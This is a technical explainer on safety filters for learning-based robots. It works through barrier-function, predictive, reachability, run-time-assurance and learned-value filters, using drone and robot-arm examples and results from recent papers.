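Suppose a drone is 3 metres from an obstacle, must stay at least 1 metre away, and is flying straight towards it at 2 metres per second. Let α₁ and α₂ both be 2, which makes both coefficients in the inequality equal to 4. Rahmadiansah (2026) used the same values in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*. If u is the acceleration away from the obstacle, then

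h = 3² − 1 = 8

h′ = 2 × 3 × (−2) = −12

h″ = 2 × 2² + 2 × 3 × u = 8 + 6u

The filter therefore requires

(8 + 6u) + 4 × (−12) + 4 × 8 ≥ 0

which gives u ≥ 1.33 metres per second squared. The starting state also has to pass the first-order test, and it does, since ψ = −12 + 2 × 8 = 4. Rahmadiansah rewrites this test as a limit on closing speed:

closing speed ≤ α₁·(‖r‖² − R²) / (2‖r‖)

At 3 metres the limit is 2.67 metres per second, so a drone approaching at 4 metres per second would fail the test and the guarantee would not cover it.

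If the policy proposes accelerating towards the obstacle at 1 m/s², the filter changes the command to an acceleration of 1.33 m/s² away from it. The filter doesn't change the command if the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s². If the drone were also moving sideways at 2 m/s, ‖v‖² would double and the required braking would drop to zero. This makes sense because the drone's straight path would pass the obstacle at a distance of 2.1 metres.

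To stop just at the margin, the drone would need only 1 metre per second squared of steady braking, since 2²/(2 × 2) = 1. The filter requires a third more because it brakes hardest at the start and then eases off. If the policy keeps pushing towards the obstacle and the filter always applies the least braking allowed, h follows the curve (8 + 4t)·e^(−2t), and the approach looks like this:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) |
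|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The values of α₁ and α₂ determine when braking begins. If both were 3, the drone would not have to brake yet and could accelerate towards the obstacle at up to 1.33 metres per second squared. If the policy always took the maximum allowed acceleration, it would later have to brake at up to about 1.7 metres per second squared. Larger values therefore let the policy act freely for longer but require stronger braking afterwards.

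In Rahmadiansah's simulations, a conventional controller tracked a path that led through the obstacles. Without the filter, the drone broke the required clearance by 1.59 metres in a scene with one obstacle and by 1.42 metres with three. With the filter, it never broke the clearance, but it came within about a millimetre of doing so. Such close approaches are normal for a filter that changes commands as little as possible, so the chosen distance R has to cover every error in the sensors and the model.

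### A filtered policy in forest flight

A team at Zhejiang University put such a filter on a drone that flies by camera. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that takes in a depth image of 100 by 60 pixels, along with the drone's velocity, orientation, previous command, altitude and the position of the goal. It outputs a thrust and three attitude angles 100 times a second, and a PX4 autopilot turns these into motor speeds. (This is a different team from the one behind *Back to Newton's Laws*, whose first author is also named Zhang.)

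The policy learned with PPO on 1,000 simulated drones at once. One part of the reward measured progress along the shortest obstacle-free route to the goal, which taught the policy to fly around dead ends. Another part used a first-order barrier:

safety reward = b′ + γ·b, limited to between −2 and 0

Here b is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin, and γ plays the role of α. The policy loses reward when it breaks the barrier condition and gains nothing extra for staying further away. A large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh this penalty, so the team added a filter that runs during flight.

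The filter builds a set of 3D points from the depth image and finds the one nearest to the drone. It converts the policy's thrust and attitude into an acceleration, then solves the quadratic program with the second-order condition for that point. This takes about 91 microseconds on average, less than 1 percent of the time between commands.

The paper defines r as the vector from the drone to the obstacle, but its derivatives are correct only if r points from the obstacle to the drone. With r as defined, the formulas would give the wrong sign for the drone's motion in the worked example, as if it were moving away from the obstacle. The filter would then let the drone accelerate towards the obstacle as hard as it could, and would prevent only braking harder than 14.7 metres per second squared. The filter improved the results, so the mistake is probably in the description and not in the software,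 but anyone who builds the filter from the paper needs to reverse the vector.

The team flew 50 simulated trials in each of eight new scenes to measure what each part contributed. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Target speed | Route reward only | Route and barrier rewards | Both rewards and the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 62.25 | 84.5 | 88.75 |
| 5 m/s | 67.75 | 94 | 100 |
| 7 m/s | 56.25 | 52.25 | 75 |
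| 9 m/s | 43.75 | 37.25 | 47.5 |

The last two columns show the effect of the filter. It helped at every speed, most at 7 metres per second, where it raised the success rate by almost 23 points while reducing the average speed only from 6.99 to 6.79 metres per second. The gain at 3 metres per second is small and could be due to chance. At 9 metres per second, the full system did only slightly better than the policy trained with the route reward alone, because the barrier reward had made the unfiltered policy worse at that speed. The team did not test the filter without the barrier reward, so it is unclear whether a filtered policy still benefits from that reward at the two highest speeds.

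The paper describes the filter as enforcing strict collision avoidance, yet a quarter of the filtered flights failed at 7 metres per second and more than half failed at 9. The success rates count a flight as failed whether it collided or just didn't reach the goal, so they don't show how often the filter failed to prevent a collision.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the full system with two that had no such filter, the conventional planner EGO-Planner and their implementation of the policy from *Back to Newton's Laws*. Each system made ten flights in each of four scenes at every speed. The figures are again success rates in percent.

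| Target speed | Full system with filter | Policy from *Back to Newton's Laws* | EGO-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 87.5 | 75 | 20 |
| 5 m/s | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 7 m/s | 42.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 9 m/s | 25 | 17.5 | 0 |

The filtered system did best throughout, although its lead at 9 metres per second amounts to three flights out of 40. The older policy had flown through a real forest at up to 20 metres per second, so these scenes must have been very hard for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of its failures to how it chose its heading, since the camera tilted towards the ground or the sky whenever the drone accelerated or braked hard. The comparison with the older policy therefore tests whole systems, and most of the evidence for the filter comes from comparing results with and without it.

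On real hardware, the drone flew back and forth through a 15-metre indoor course whose obstacles the team rearranged before each flight. In a forest, it flew more than 35 metres at an average of 7 metres per second and a top speed of 7.5. It did all sensing and computing on board. These flights show that the complete system works at speed among real trees. They do not show how many collisions the filter prevented, because the team compared the system indoors with a newer version of EGO-Planner but not with the same policy without the filter.

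### What the guarantee assumes

Mathematically, h never becomes negative if h and ψ are nonnegative at the start and the drone's actual acceleration satisfies the inequality from then on. On a real machine, this guarantee depends on a correct dynamics model, a known state, sufficient actuator force and a valid h.

The filter predicts the effect of each command from a model of the dynamics, so that model has to be correct. The filter in the forest flights treats the drone as a point that immediately accelerates as commanded. A real quadrotor would first have to tilt by about 8 degrees to produce the 1.33 metres per second squared in the worked example. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that a machine subject to disturbances stays inside a somewhat larger set than the intended one. Engineers can make up for this with a bigger margin if they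 know how large the disturbances can get. The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a filter running 100 times a second holds each command for 10 milliseconds, during which a drone at 7.5 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres.

The filter also needs the drone's true velocity and the true position of every obstacle that matters. Zhang et al. estimate the velocity from a camera and an IMU, and the filter can consider only obstacles that the depth camera has seen. It also uses only the nearest point, which may not be the most urgent one. Suppose a drone is flying at 7 metres per second past a tree 1.5 metres to its side. A trunk straight ahead becomes the nearest point only once it is less than 1.5 metres away, and the drone would then have to decelerate at more than 16 metres per second squared to stop before hitting it. Rahmadiansah and Liu et al. describe filters that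 avoid this problem by including a separate constraint for each nearby obstacle, but these filters assume the obstacles' positions are known.

Sufficient actuator force means that the motors can always carry out some command that satisfies the inequality. In the worked example, a drone that can brake at 1.33 metres per second squared has enough. But the first-order test also passes a drone closing at 2.67 metres per second from the same distance, which would need to brake at 2.96 metres per second squared. The motors must be strong enough for the most demanding state that passes the test. With several obstacles, it may be impossible to satisfy all the constraints at once, even if each can be satisfied on its own. For machines with linear dynamics, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests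 that can establish in advance where the quadratic program has a solution. When it has none, the program returns no command and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

Finally, h must be valid, meaning that an allowed command exists at every state in the set the filter protects. A function can describe the constraint correctly and still not be valid. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (2024) warns that this often happens when the command drops out of the inequality at certain states. Suppose a drone moving along a line must stay within 1 metre of a centre point, and an engineer chooses h = 1 − x², where x is its position. Then h″ = −2v² − 2x·u, so the command has no effect on h″ at the centre, where x = 0. With both coefficients equal to 4, the second-order condition there becomes −2v² + 4 ≥ 0. A drone crossing the centre at 5 metres per second passes the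 first-order test, but no command can satisfy the second-order condition, however strong the motors are.

Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct a valid h with the actuator limits already included. The engineer chooses an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest safety margin that the machine would have during that manoeuvre if it began now. For the drone flying down a corridor towards a wall, this reproduces the formula for its safe set:

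h = d − v²/10 − 1

where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed. Because h includes the speed, the command already appears in its first derivative, so one application of the barrier condition is enough. Full braking keeps h constant, so an allowed command always exists. For more complicated machines there is seldom such a simple formula. A computer can simulate the manoeuvre instead, but the filter also needs to know how h changes with every part of the state, and the cost of calculating that grows quickly as the state gets larger.

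## How can a filter look ahead before it allows a command?

A barrier filter relies on its function h to account for the future, and a valid h is often hard to find. Other filters look ahead explicitly. A predictive safety filter allows a command only after it has planned a safe path onward. Reachability analysis calculates in advance whether the machine can still avoid failure from each state. A third approach, common in aviation, keeps a simple trusted controller ready and switches to it while that controller can still save the machine.

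### Planning a way out before every command

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced a predictive safety filter that can work with any learning algorithm. At every time step it takes the current state x(0) and searches for a sequence of N commands:

minimize ‖u_proposed − u(0)‖

subject to, for every step i from 0 to N − 1:

x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i))

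x(i) and u(i) stay within their limits

and, at the end of the plan, x(N) lies in the terminal set

The terminal set contains states in which a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as hovering well clear of any obstacle. The machine receives only the first command, u(0). The remaining commands show that the machine can stay safe afterward.

The corridor drone must again stay at least 1 metre from the end wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The filter plans 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the terminal set is hovering at least 1 metre from the wall. The drone is 8.5 metres away, flying at 8 metres per second, and the policy proposes to hold that speed. One step later the drone would be 7.7 metres away and would need 6.4 metres to stop, so a valid plan exists and the filter sends the command unchanged. At the next step the policy again proposes to hold its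 speed, but the drone would then stop only half a metre from the wall, even with full braking afterwards. The filter therefore sends the closest command that begins a valid plan, which is to brake at about 3.1 metres per second squared.

When the search finds no plan of the full length, the filter falls back on the previous plan. The machine has carried out only the first of that plan's N commands. If the model is exact, the machine is now at the plan's second state, and the remaining N − 1 commands still lead to the terminal set. The filter shortens its horizon by one step and searches again, and this search must have a solution because the rest of the old plan is one. The filter can repeat this until the machine reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over, so a machine that starts with a valid plan always has one.

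A longer plan lets the drone fly faster but takes more computation. In the example, 20 steps of full braking remove 10 metres per second. Cruising uses up the first step, so the filter would not let the drone cruise faster than 9.5 metres per second, even in an endless corridor. With four motor commands per step, the solver already has to choose 80 numbers for this plan, compared with four for a barrier filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) fly such filters on small Crazyflie drones. They point out that predictive filters usually need more computation during operation than other filters but less beforehand, because nobody has to calculate the whole safe set.

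No real machine follows its plan exactly, so the plan needs a reserve. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's version, a plan may use only the fraction 1 − ε(i) of each limit when it looks i steps ahead:

ε(i) = ε·(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

Here ε sets the size of the reserve, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is smaller for machines that correct deviations quickly. With the values in their example, 0.02 and 0.99, the plan gives up 2 percent of each limit after one step and about 38 percent after 20. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a more general form that follows a whole set of possible states through the plan:

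X(i+1) contains f(x, u(i)) + w, for every x in X(i) and every w in W

W contains every model error that the engineers consider possible. The predicted trajectories for all of these errors must stay within the limits and end inside the terminal set. This form of the filter can also minimize changes to several upcoming commands instead of only the first, but it then has to predict what the policy will propose.

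Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that their filter keeps every constraint satisfied for all time with a chosen probability. The proof requires a valid plan at the start and a model whose errors stay below a bound with that same probability. For any amount of constraint tightening, the guarantee holds if this bound is small enough. In their example, they chose the amount of tightening by running many simulations.

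In that example, the policy had to learn to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging straight down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The terminal set was the region within 30 degrees of straight down at low speed, so every plan had to end with the pendulum near the bottom again. The filter planned 20 steps ahead in real time. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, the policy got the pendulum upright without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the learning policy broke the limits. However, a pendulum has only two state variables, and this one had no sensors or motors that could malfunction.

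In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) address a weakness in their earlier filter, which can fail and put the machine at risk if the machine deviates even slightly from the model. They add a second planning problem that penalises plans for breaking the constraints instead of forbidding it. This problem always has a solution, and its commands steer the machine back towards states where the original problem has one too.

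### Calculating the safe set in advance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, before the machine moves, the states from which a controller can keep it safe. It uses a margin l(x), usually the distance to the nearest limit, which is positive while the machine is within its limits and negative once it breaks them. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have, starting from state x, if the controller always chooses the best command and an imaginary opponent always chooses the worst disturbance. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can keep the machine safe forever. Otherwise the opponent can force a failure, so the states where V(x) is zero or more make up the largest possible safe set.

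In the corridor without wind, the best command is full braking, so V is the function that the emergency-manoeuvre method gave for distance d and speed v:

V = d − 1 − v²/10

If gusts can push the drone towards the wall with up to 1 metre per second squared, only 4 of its 5 metres per second squared of braking remain, and

V = d − 1 − v²/8

At 10 metres per second, the drone now has to start braking 12.5 metres before the limit instead of 10.

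Few machines have such a formula, so a computer calculates V on a grid of states. In discrete time, the rule is

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

where u is the command and d is now the disturbance. The computer begins with V = l and applies the rule to every grid point again and again until the values stop changing. Each pass adds one step of look-ahead.

The filter built on V is very simple:

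u = the policy's command, if V(x) > 0

u = the safest command, otherwise

The safest command raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. The filter allows any command from the policy inside the safe set and intervenes only at the boundary.

The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, two state variables need 10,000 grid points and four need 100 million. Six need a trillion, which take up about 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. The 17-number quadrotor state from *Learning to Fly in Seconds* would need 10³⁴. Looking up a value in the finished table takes almost no time, but any change in the assumed disturbances or obstacles requires recalculating the table. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) report that earlier work on updating the analysis with new data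 could handle only about two dimensions. To speed up the updates, they split large models into smaller ones, started each calculation from the previous answer and refined the grid only where necessary. Updates became at least ten times faster, and the method worked in simulation on a quadrotor with ten state variables, flying close to hover.

### A quadrotor that started in free fall

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested reachability on real quadrotors that learned to fly up and down near the floor. They limited the model to two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, so that reachability could be computed on a grid. A conventional controller kept the drone level and stopped it from drifting sideways, and motion capture measured its state. The learned part was a handful of feedback gains,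 far simpler than a neural network. The filter had to keep the altitude between 0 and 2.8 metres.

In the first flight, every gain started at zero, so the drone immediately dropped. When it reached the boundary of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the floor. For about the next half-minute, the learning controller repeatedly let the drone sink and the filter stopped its fall, a rapid alternation called chattering. The interventions also slowed learning, because data recorded while the filter was in charge contained little information about the effects of the learning controller's own commands. After about 40 seconds, the controller got the drone to climb. After 60, the drone roughly followed a path that alternated between 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres above the floor, and it never crashed during the flight.

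This flight assumed that unmodelled forces could change the acceleration by at most 1.5 metres per second squared. A bound that is too wide shrinks the safe set unnecessarily, and one that is too narrow makes the guarantee wrong, so in the second flight the software estimated the bound from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value along with its uncertainty. Ten seconds of flight data gave a new bound, and recalculating the safe set took about 2 seconds, but the new set turned out to be too large.

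A second check caught the mistake. The software continuously compared the measured forces with the assumed bound and let the learning controller fly only if

V(x) > 0 and probability(disturbance within the bound, given the latest data) > threshold

When the measured forces neared the edge of the bound, the probability fell and the safety controller took over early, which kept the drone away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, another recalculation gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene again.

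In the last experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan near the floor that they had not included in the model. Without the check, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, even though the filter was working as designed. With the check, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow.

The theory also shows that the assumed disturbance bound does not have to hold everywhere. If the real disturbance stays within the bound all along one contour of V between the drone and the edge of the safe set, the safety controller can keep the drone inside that contour. The check in the fan experiment used a faster approximation that tests only the drone's present state, so it did not guarantee lasting safety.

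### Switching to a trusted fallback

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as three parts: a fallback controller, a monitor that decides whether a proposed command is safe, and a rule for changing the command if it is not. Engineers built systems from such parts long before they controlled robots with neural networks. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers install new control software on a running system without having to trust the software. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple, thoroughly tested controller stands by, and a small decision program chooses between them.

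Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance. It lets them apply the most demanding verification to the small monitor and fallback instead of the complex controller. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system applies the same idea to a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path of one fixed escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares that path with a terrain map. It takes control only when waiting longer would bring the escape path too close to the ground.

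The switching condition depends on the recovery set, the states from which the fallback can keep the machine within its limits. For a simple fallback near a resting point, engineers can often find an energy-like function

E(x) = xᵀPx

that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. P is a matrix that weights the parts of the state. They then look for the largest number c such that every state with E(x) ≤ c respects all the limits. A machine inside that region stays inside it under the fallback, because E cannot rise. For larger manoeuvres, the monitor can simulate the fallback, as the F-16 does, or use a reachability value.

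The monitor must switch before the machine leaves the recovery set, so it has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose the corridor drone flies at 10 metres per second, full braking is the fallback, and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the policy accelerates towards the wall at 5 metres per second squared until the next check. In that time the drone covers 1.03 metres and reaches 10.5 metres per second, and it then needs another 11.03 metres to stop. The monitor must switch when the drone is about 12.1 metres from its limit, even though the drone could stop within 10 metres if it braked immediately. Sensor delay adds to that distance. Engineers usually set a stricter condition for returning control to the policy, since a single threshold can make the system switch back and forth.

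This kind of filter needs little computation, but a weak fallback makes it very cautious. If the fallback braked at only 2 metres per second squared, stopping from the same speed would take 25 metres, and the filter would have to take over from the policy much earlier. Unlike a barrier or predictive filter, this kind also replaces the whole command, including any harmless parts.

### Learning the value when no grid can hold it

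For machines with many state variables, researchers train a neural network to estimate the safety value. The method resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, with one important difference. An ordinary critic predicts the sum of future rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad moment. A safety critic predicts the smallest future margin. Its training target is

(1 − γ)·g′ + γ·min{ g′, Q(x′, u′, d′) }

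where g′ is the margin in the next state x′, Q is the critic's own estimate for what follows, u′ and d′ are the next command and disturbance, and γ is the discount factor, which here helps the training settle.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, use a related method without a disturbance. Their filter learns from recorded motion alone, with no model of the machine. One network estimates the value V. Another estimates how fast V changes under each command, using two outputs, a(x) and b(x). The filter then solves a quadratic program with the constraint

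a(x)·u − max over u′ of a(x)·u′ + b(x) ≥ −α·V(x)

The left side is the predicted rate of change of V, and b(x) is the best rate that any command can achieve. This is the barrier condition with a learned value in place of a hand-designed h. Because the networks learn the two sides separately, their estimates can conflict and leave no allowed command. When this happens, the filter sends the command with the highest predicted rate of change of V.

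Kim and Kim tested the filter on simulated systems. For a point that accelerates along a line, the learned value matched the exact solution at four sampling intervals. After training, the filter ran a million times on each of four systems. It always found an allowed command for the moving point, a balancing pendulum and a double pendulum. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose foot contacts break the method's assumptions, it found none in 0.23 percent of calls. They also report that the filter substantially reduced failures while other policies were learning, but it starts untrained and needs some failures to learn from.

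Disturbances make the problem harder, because the filter has to consider the worst one for every command. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, train two networks against each other. One chooses commands that raise the safety value, and the other chooses disturbances that lower it. The resulting filter finds the closest command to the proposed one for which

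Q(x, u, worst disturbance) ≥ β(V(x))

The function β sets how much of the current safety value must remain after one step. With β(V) = 0.9·V, for example, a command may reduce that value by at most a tenth. The disturbance network estimates the worst disturbance directly, so the filter does not have to search for it.

On a pendulum with two state variables, the learned safe set nearly matched the exact one computed on a grid. The filter was also tested on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, which had to walk forward while a force of up to 50 newtons pushed its body from any direction. A trial failed if a corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16 percent of 50 trials. A filter that switched to a learned fallback raised this to 38 percent, and the new filter raised it to 100 percent. The switching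 filter switched only when the estimated value was almost zero, so even a small error in the estimate made it act too late. Its frequent switching also kept the robot from making much progress.

Even after fifty safe trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 6 percent. The comparison also favours the new filter, because the filter predicted the pushes with the same network that chose them. The experiment therefore shows little about how the filter handles pushes that it predicts badly.

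So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, question whether a safety value should measure distance at all. Compare two drones in the windless corridor. One hovers 2.6 metres from the wall. The other is 9 metres away and approaching at 8 metres per second. Both have a reachability value of 1.6 metres, because the moving drone can also stop with 1.6 metres to spare. But a gust that suddenly added 1 metre per second towards the wall would make the moving drone break its limit, while the hovering one could withstand almost 4. LEAP, short for Least-Effort Adversarial Potential, measures this tolerance:

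J(x) = the smallest total disturbance effort that can cause a failure while the fallback is in control

The filter switches to the fallback when J(x) falls to a chosen budget D. If a failure still happened, there must have been a last moment before it when J equalled D, and the fallback was in control from then on. By the definition of J, causing the failure took an effort of at least D after that moment, so a disturbance with a total effort below D cannot cause one. A limit on total effort permits short, violent gusts, whereas ordinary robust reachability has to assume that the strongest gust could blow forever. The budget stated by So and colleagues covers the whole run, and even a light steady wind would eventually use it up, but the proof counts only the effort after J last equalled D.

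In simulation, LEAP was compared with filters based on learned reachability values and hand-designed barriers. When each filter had to stay safe in at least 95 percent of runs, a car with noisy steering reached its goal fastest with LEAP. LEAP also gave the best balance between safety and progress for a robot crossing a crowd of faster-moving agents, and for six robots that swapped places while their motors lagged behind their commands. In the hardware test, a Go2 walked between waypoints while a Crazyflie drone randomly turned towards it, although the simulated drone had always flown straight during training. LEAP had the best safety rate and brought the robot closest to its final waypoint, followed by the reachability filter trained against disturbances.

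### What guarantee remains with a neural network

The proofs for all of these learned filters apply to the exact value, which a network only approximates. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) point out that the error can go either way, so a network can label an unsafe state safe with no warning in its output. If the estimated value in the corridor is 0.5 metres too high, a switching filter brakes 0.5 metres too late and the drone stops 0.5 metres from the wall instead of 1 metre. A known upper limit on the error would solve the problem, since the filter could act that much earlier, but ordinary training does not provide one. For this reason, So and colleagues say that their guarantees do not automatically extend to the learned version.

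Some methods try to make the network err on the side of caution. Jang and Xiao build a bound on the value into the network's structure. *ConDR* (2026) learns deliberately cautious values and tests them as switching filters, including on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables. Its collision rates were the lowest of the methods compared, but they were only sometimes zero, so its caution did not guarantee safety.

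A stronger option is to verify the network after training. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) searches for states where the learned value breaks the safety conditions, trains on those counterexamples, and repeats until it finds no more. It then uses calculated bounds to check the conditions over whole regions of states. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds the filter in the form of a quadratic-program solver, which is easier to verify. If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds again for the states and dynamics that the check covered.

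Oh and colleagues suggest two further options for machines too complex for that kind of proof. Engineers can test the value on many sampled states and calculate a statistical bound on how often it is wrong, though the bound applies only to conditions like those they sampled. Or the filter can simulate the fallback against the learned disturbance before it allows a command, much as the F-16 simulates its escape manoeuvre. This needs a simulator that runs faster than real time, and the result depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the choice of disturbance simulated. Their own proof for the learned filter covers only disturbance policies close to the one the network learned, and it holds only if that policy is the worst of those nearby.

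According to Wang and colleagues, the choice of method depends mainly on whether engineers have an explicit model of the machine and how many state variables it has. With a model and few variables, a grid gives the closest approximation to the largest safe set, and a hand-designed barrier takes the least computation to run. With many variables, they recommend learned values. Some methods combine these designs. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), for example, describes reachability values that are allowed to fall while the machine is far from the boundary, as a barrier function is, so the filter can correct commands gradually instead of switching at the last moment.

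| Design | How it accounts for the future | Work beforehand | Work for each command | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Through the choice of h | Finding a valid h | Small quadratic program | Valid h, accurate model, sufficient actuator force |
| Predictive safety filter | Plans N steps to a terminal set | Finding a terminal set and an error bound | Optimization over N commands | A valid first plan, model errors within the bound |
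| Reachability on a grid | Calculates the worst future margin for every state | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Table lookup | Disturbances within the assumed bound, a fine enough grid |
| Simplex or run-time assurance | Checks that the fallback can still recover | Verifying the fallback and its recovery set | Simple test or one simulated manoeuvre | A reliable fallback and a switch in time |
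| Learned safety value | Estimates the worst future margin, or the disturbance needed for failure | Training, usually in simulation | Network evaluation, often with a small optimization | Separate verification of the network |

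## How can a filter protect a robot arm that acts from images?

A drone's filter can treat any contact as a failure, because the drone has no reason to touch anything. A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, and whether a touch does harm depends on the object. A grip that lifts a mug safely may crush an egg. Spills and toppled objects are even harder to describe. The filters covered so far need a function or margin they can calculate from the state, but an arm's seven joint angles don't indicate how full a cup is or how loosely plates are stacked.

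Some safety layers limit only how the arm moves and how hard it pushes, regardless of the objects around it. Others detect obstacles with cameras, or use a language model to determine what would be dangerous with a particular object in the gripper. The most ambitious are trained to recognize failures in images and predict which movements lead to them.

### Limits on motion and force

Factories mostly rely on limits that apply whatever the controller is trying to do. ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. According to The Robot Report, its 2025 revision incorporated the requirements for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. IDEC reports that the standard now sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed. IBF Solutions lists three ways for a robot and a person to share a space. The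 person can guide the arm by hand, or the robot can monitor its speed and its distance from the person, or limit its power and force so that contact does no harm.

Monitoring the distance between a person and the arm works much like the switching condition for a fallback controller. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm's hand moves towards the person at 0.5 metres per second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 to stop, the person covers 64 centimetres in that time and the arm's hand about 12. The system must therefore start reacting when they are at least 76 centimetres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. Robots that limit their force usually need no fence, but their designers have to consider cases where the person cannot move away, such as when the arm traps a person's hand against a table.

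These rules do not apply to a robot that folds laundry in someone's house, as the one in *π∗0.6* did. Part 1 of the standard, which covers the robot itself, excludes consumer products and service robots in public places (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Part 2, which covers complete installations, excludes those open to the public (ISO, 2025).

An arm also has mechanical limits of its own. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, describe a filter called Acc-CBF-QP that enforces them on any learned policy. It limits the position, speed and torque of every joint and keeps the robot's parts from hitting each other. The filter works with joint accelerations because all of these limits become linear constraints on them. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q_max, the constraint is

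acceleration ≤ −λ·(joint speed) + (λ² / 4ζ²)·(q_max − q)

This is the second-order barrier condition from the drone example, and λ and ζ determine how early the joint brakes. With λ = 10 and ζ = 1, a joint turning toward its limit at 0.4 radians per second may still speed up when it is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) away. At 0.1 radians, it must slow down at a rate of at least 1.5 radians per second squared.

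At every control step, the filter solves a quadratic program to find the allowed accelerations closest to the policy's command, then converts them into torques using a model of the robot's mass and inertia. It also estimates outside forces from the robot's measured motion, which partly corrects errors in the model.

Muraccioli and colleagues tried the filter on a seven-joint Kinova arm with a publicly available policy trained to reach for targets without any safety constraints. When the arm moved back and forth between two targets 20 centimetres apart, any loss of accuracy from the filter was smaller than half a millimetre. The team then started the arm in a posture that the policy had not started from in training. Without the filter, one joint went past its limit and the robot shut itself down, but the filter kept that joint within its limit.

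This kind of filter needs only joint sensors and a model of the robot, so engineers could also put it beneath a policy that acts from images. But it has no information about the surroundings, so an arm can stay within all of these limits and still push a pan of hot oil off a stove.

### Obstacles from camera images

A filter needs the positions of objects to keep an arm away from them, but a vision-language-action model outputs only the next movement. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate system called AEGIS, which builds the objects' geometry from camera images and uses it to filter the model's commands.

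AEGIS first gives the task instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. The instruction matters because without it, the filter might treat the bowl that the robot should pick up as an obstacle. A second network finds the named object in the image, and depth measurements from two cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of 3D points. The software discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the gripper. The barrier function h is the gap between the two, and the filter requires

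h′ ≥ −10·h

The filter lets the gripper approach an obstacle at up to 50 centimetres per second when the gap is 5 centimetres, and at up to 10 when the gap is 1 centimetre. In the team's simulations, a command of 1 moves the gripper at 20 centimetres per second. If that is the largest command the model gives along any axis, a gripper heading straight for an obstacle gets within 2 centimetres before the filter slows it down. The obstacle's ellipsoid therefore has to be accurate to about that distance.

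Hu and colleagues made a new version of the LIBERO simulation tasks, with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. The base policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. For each group of 400 episodes, the table shows the percentage without a collision and the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

| Tasks | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Success, π0.5 alone | Success, with AEGIS |
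|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
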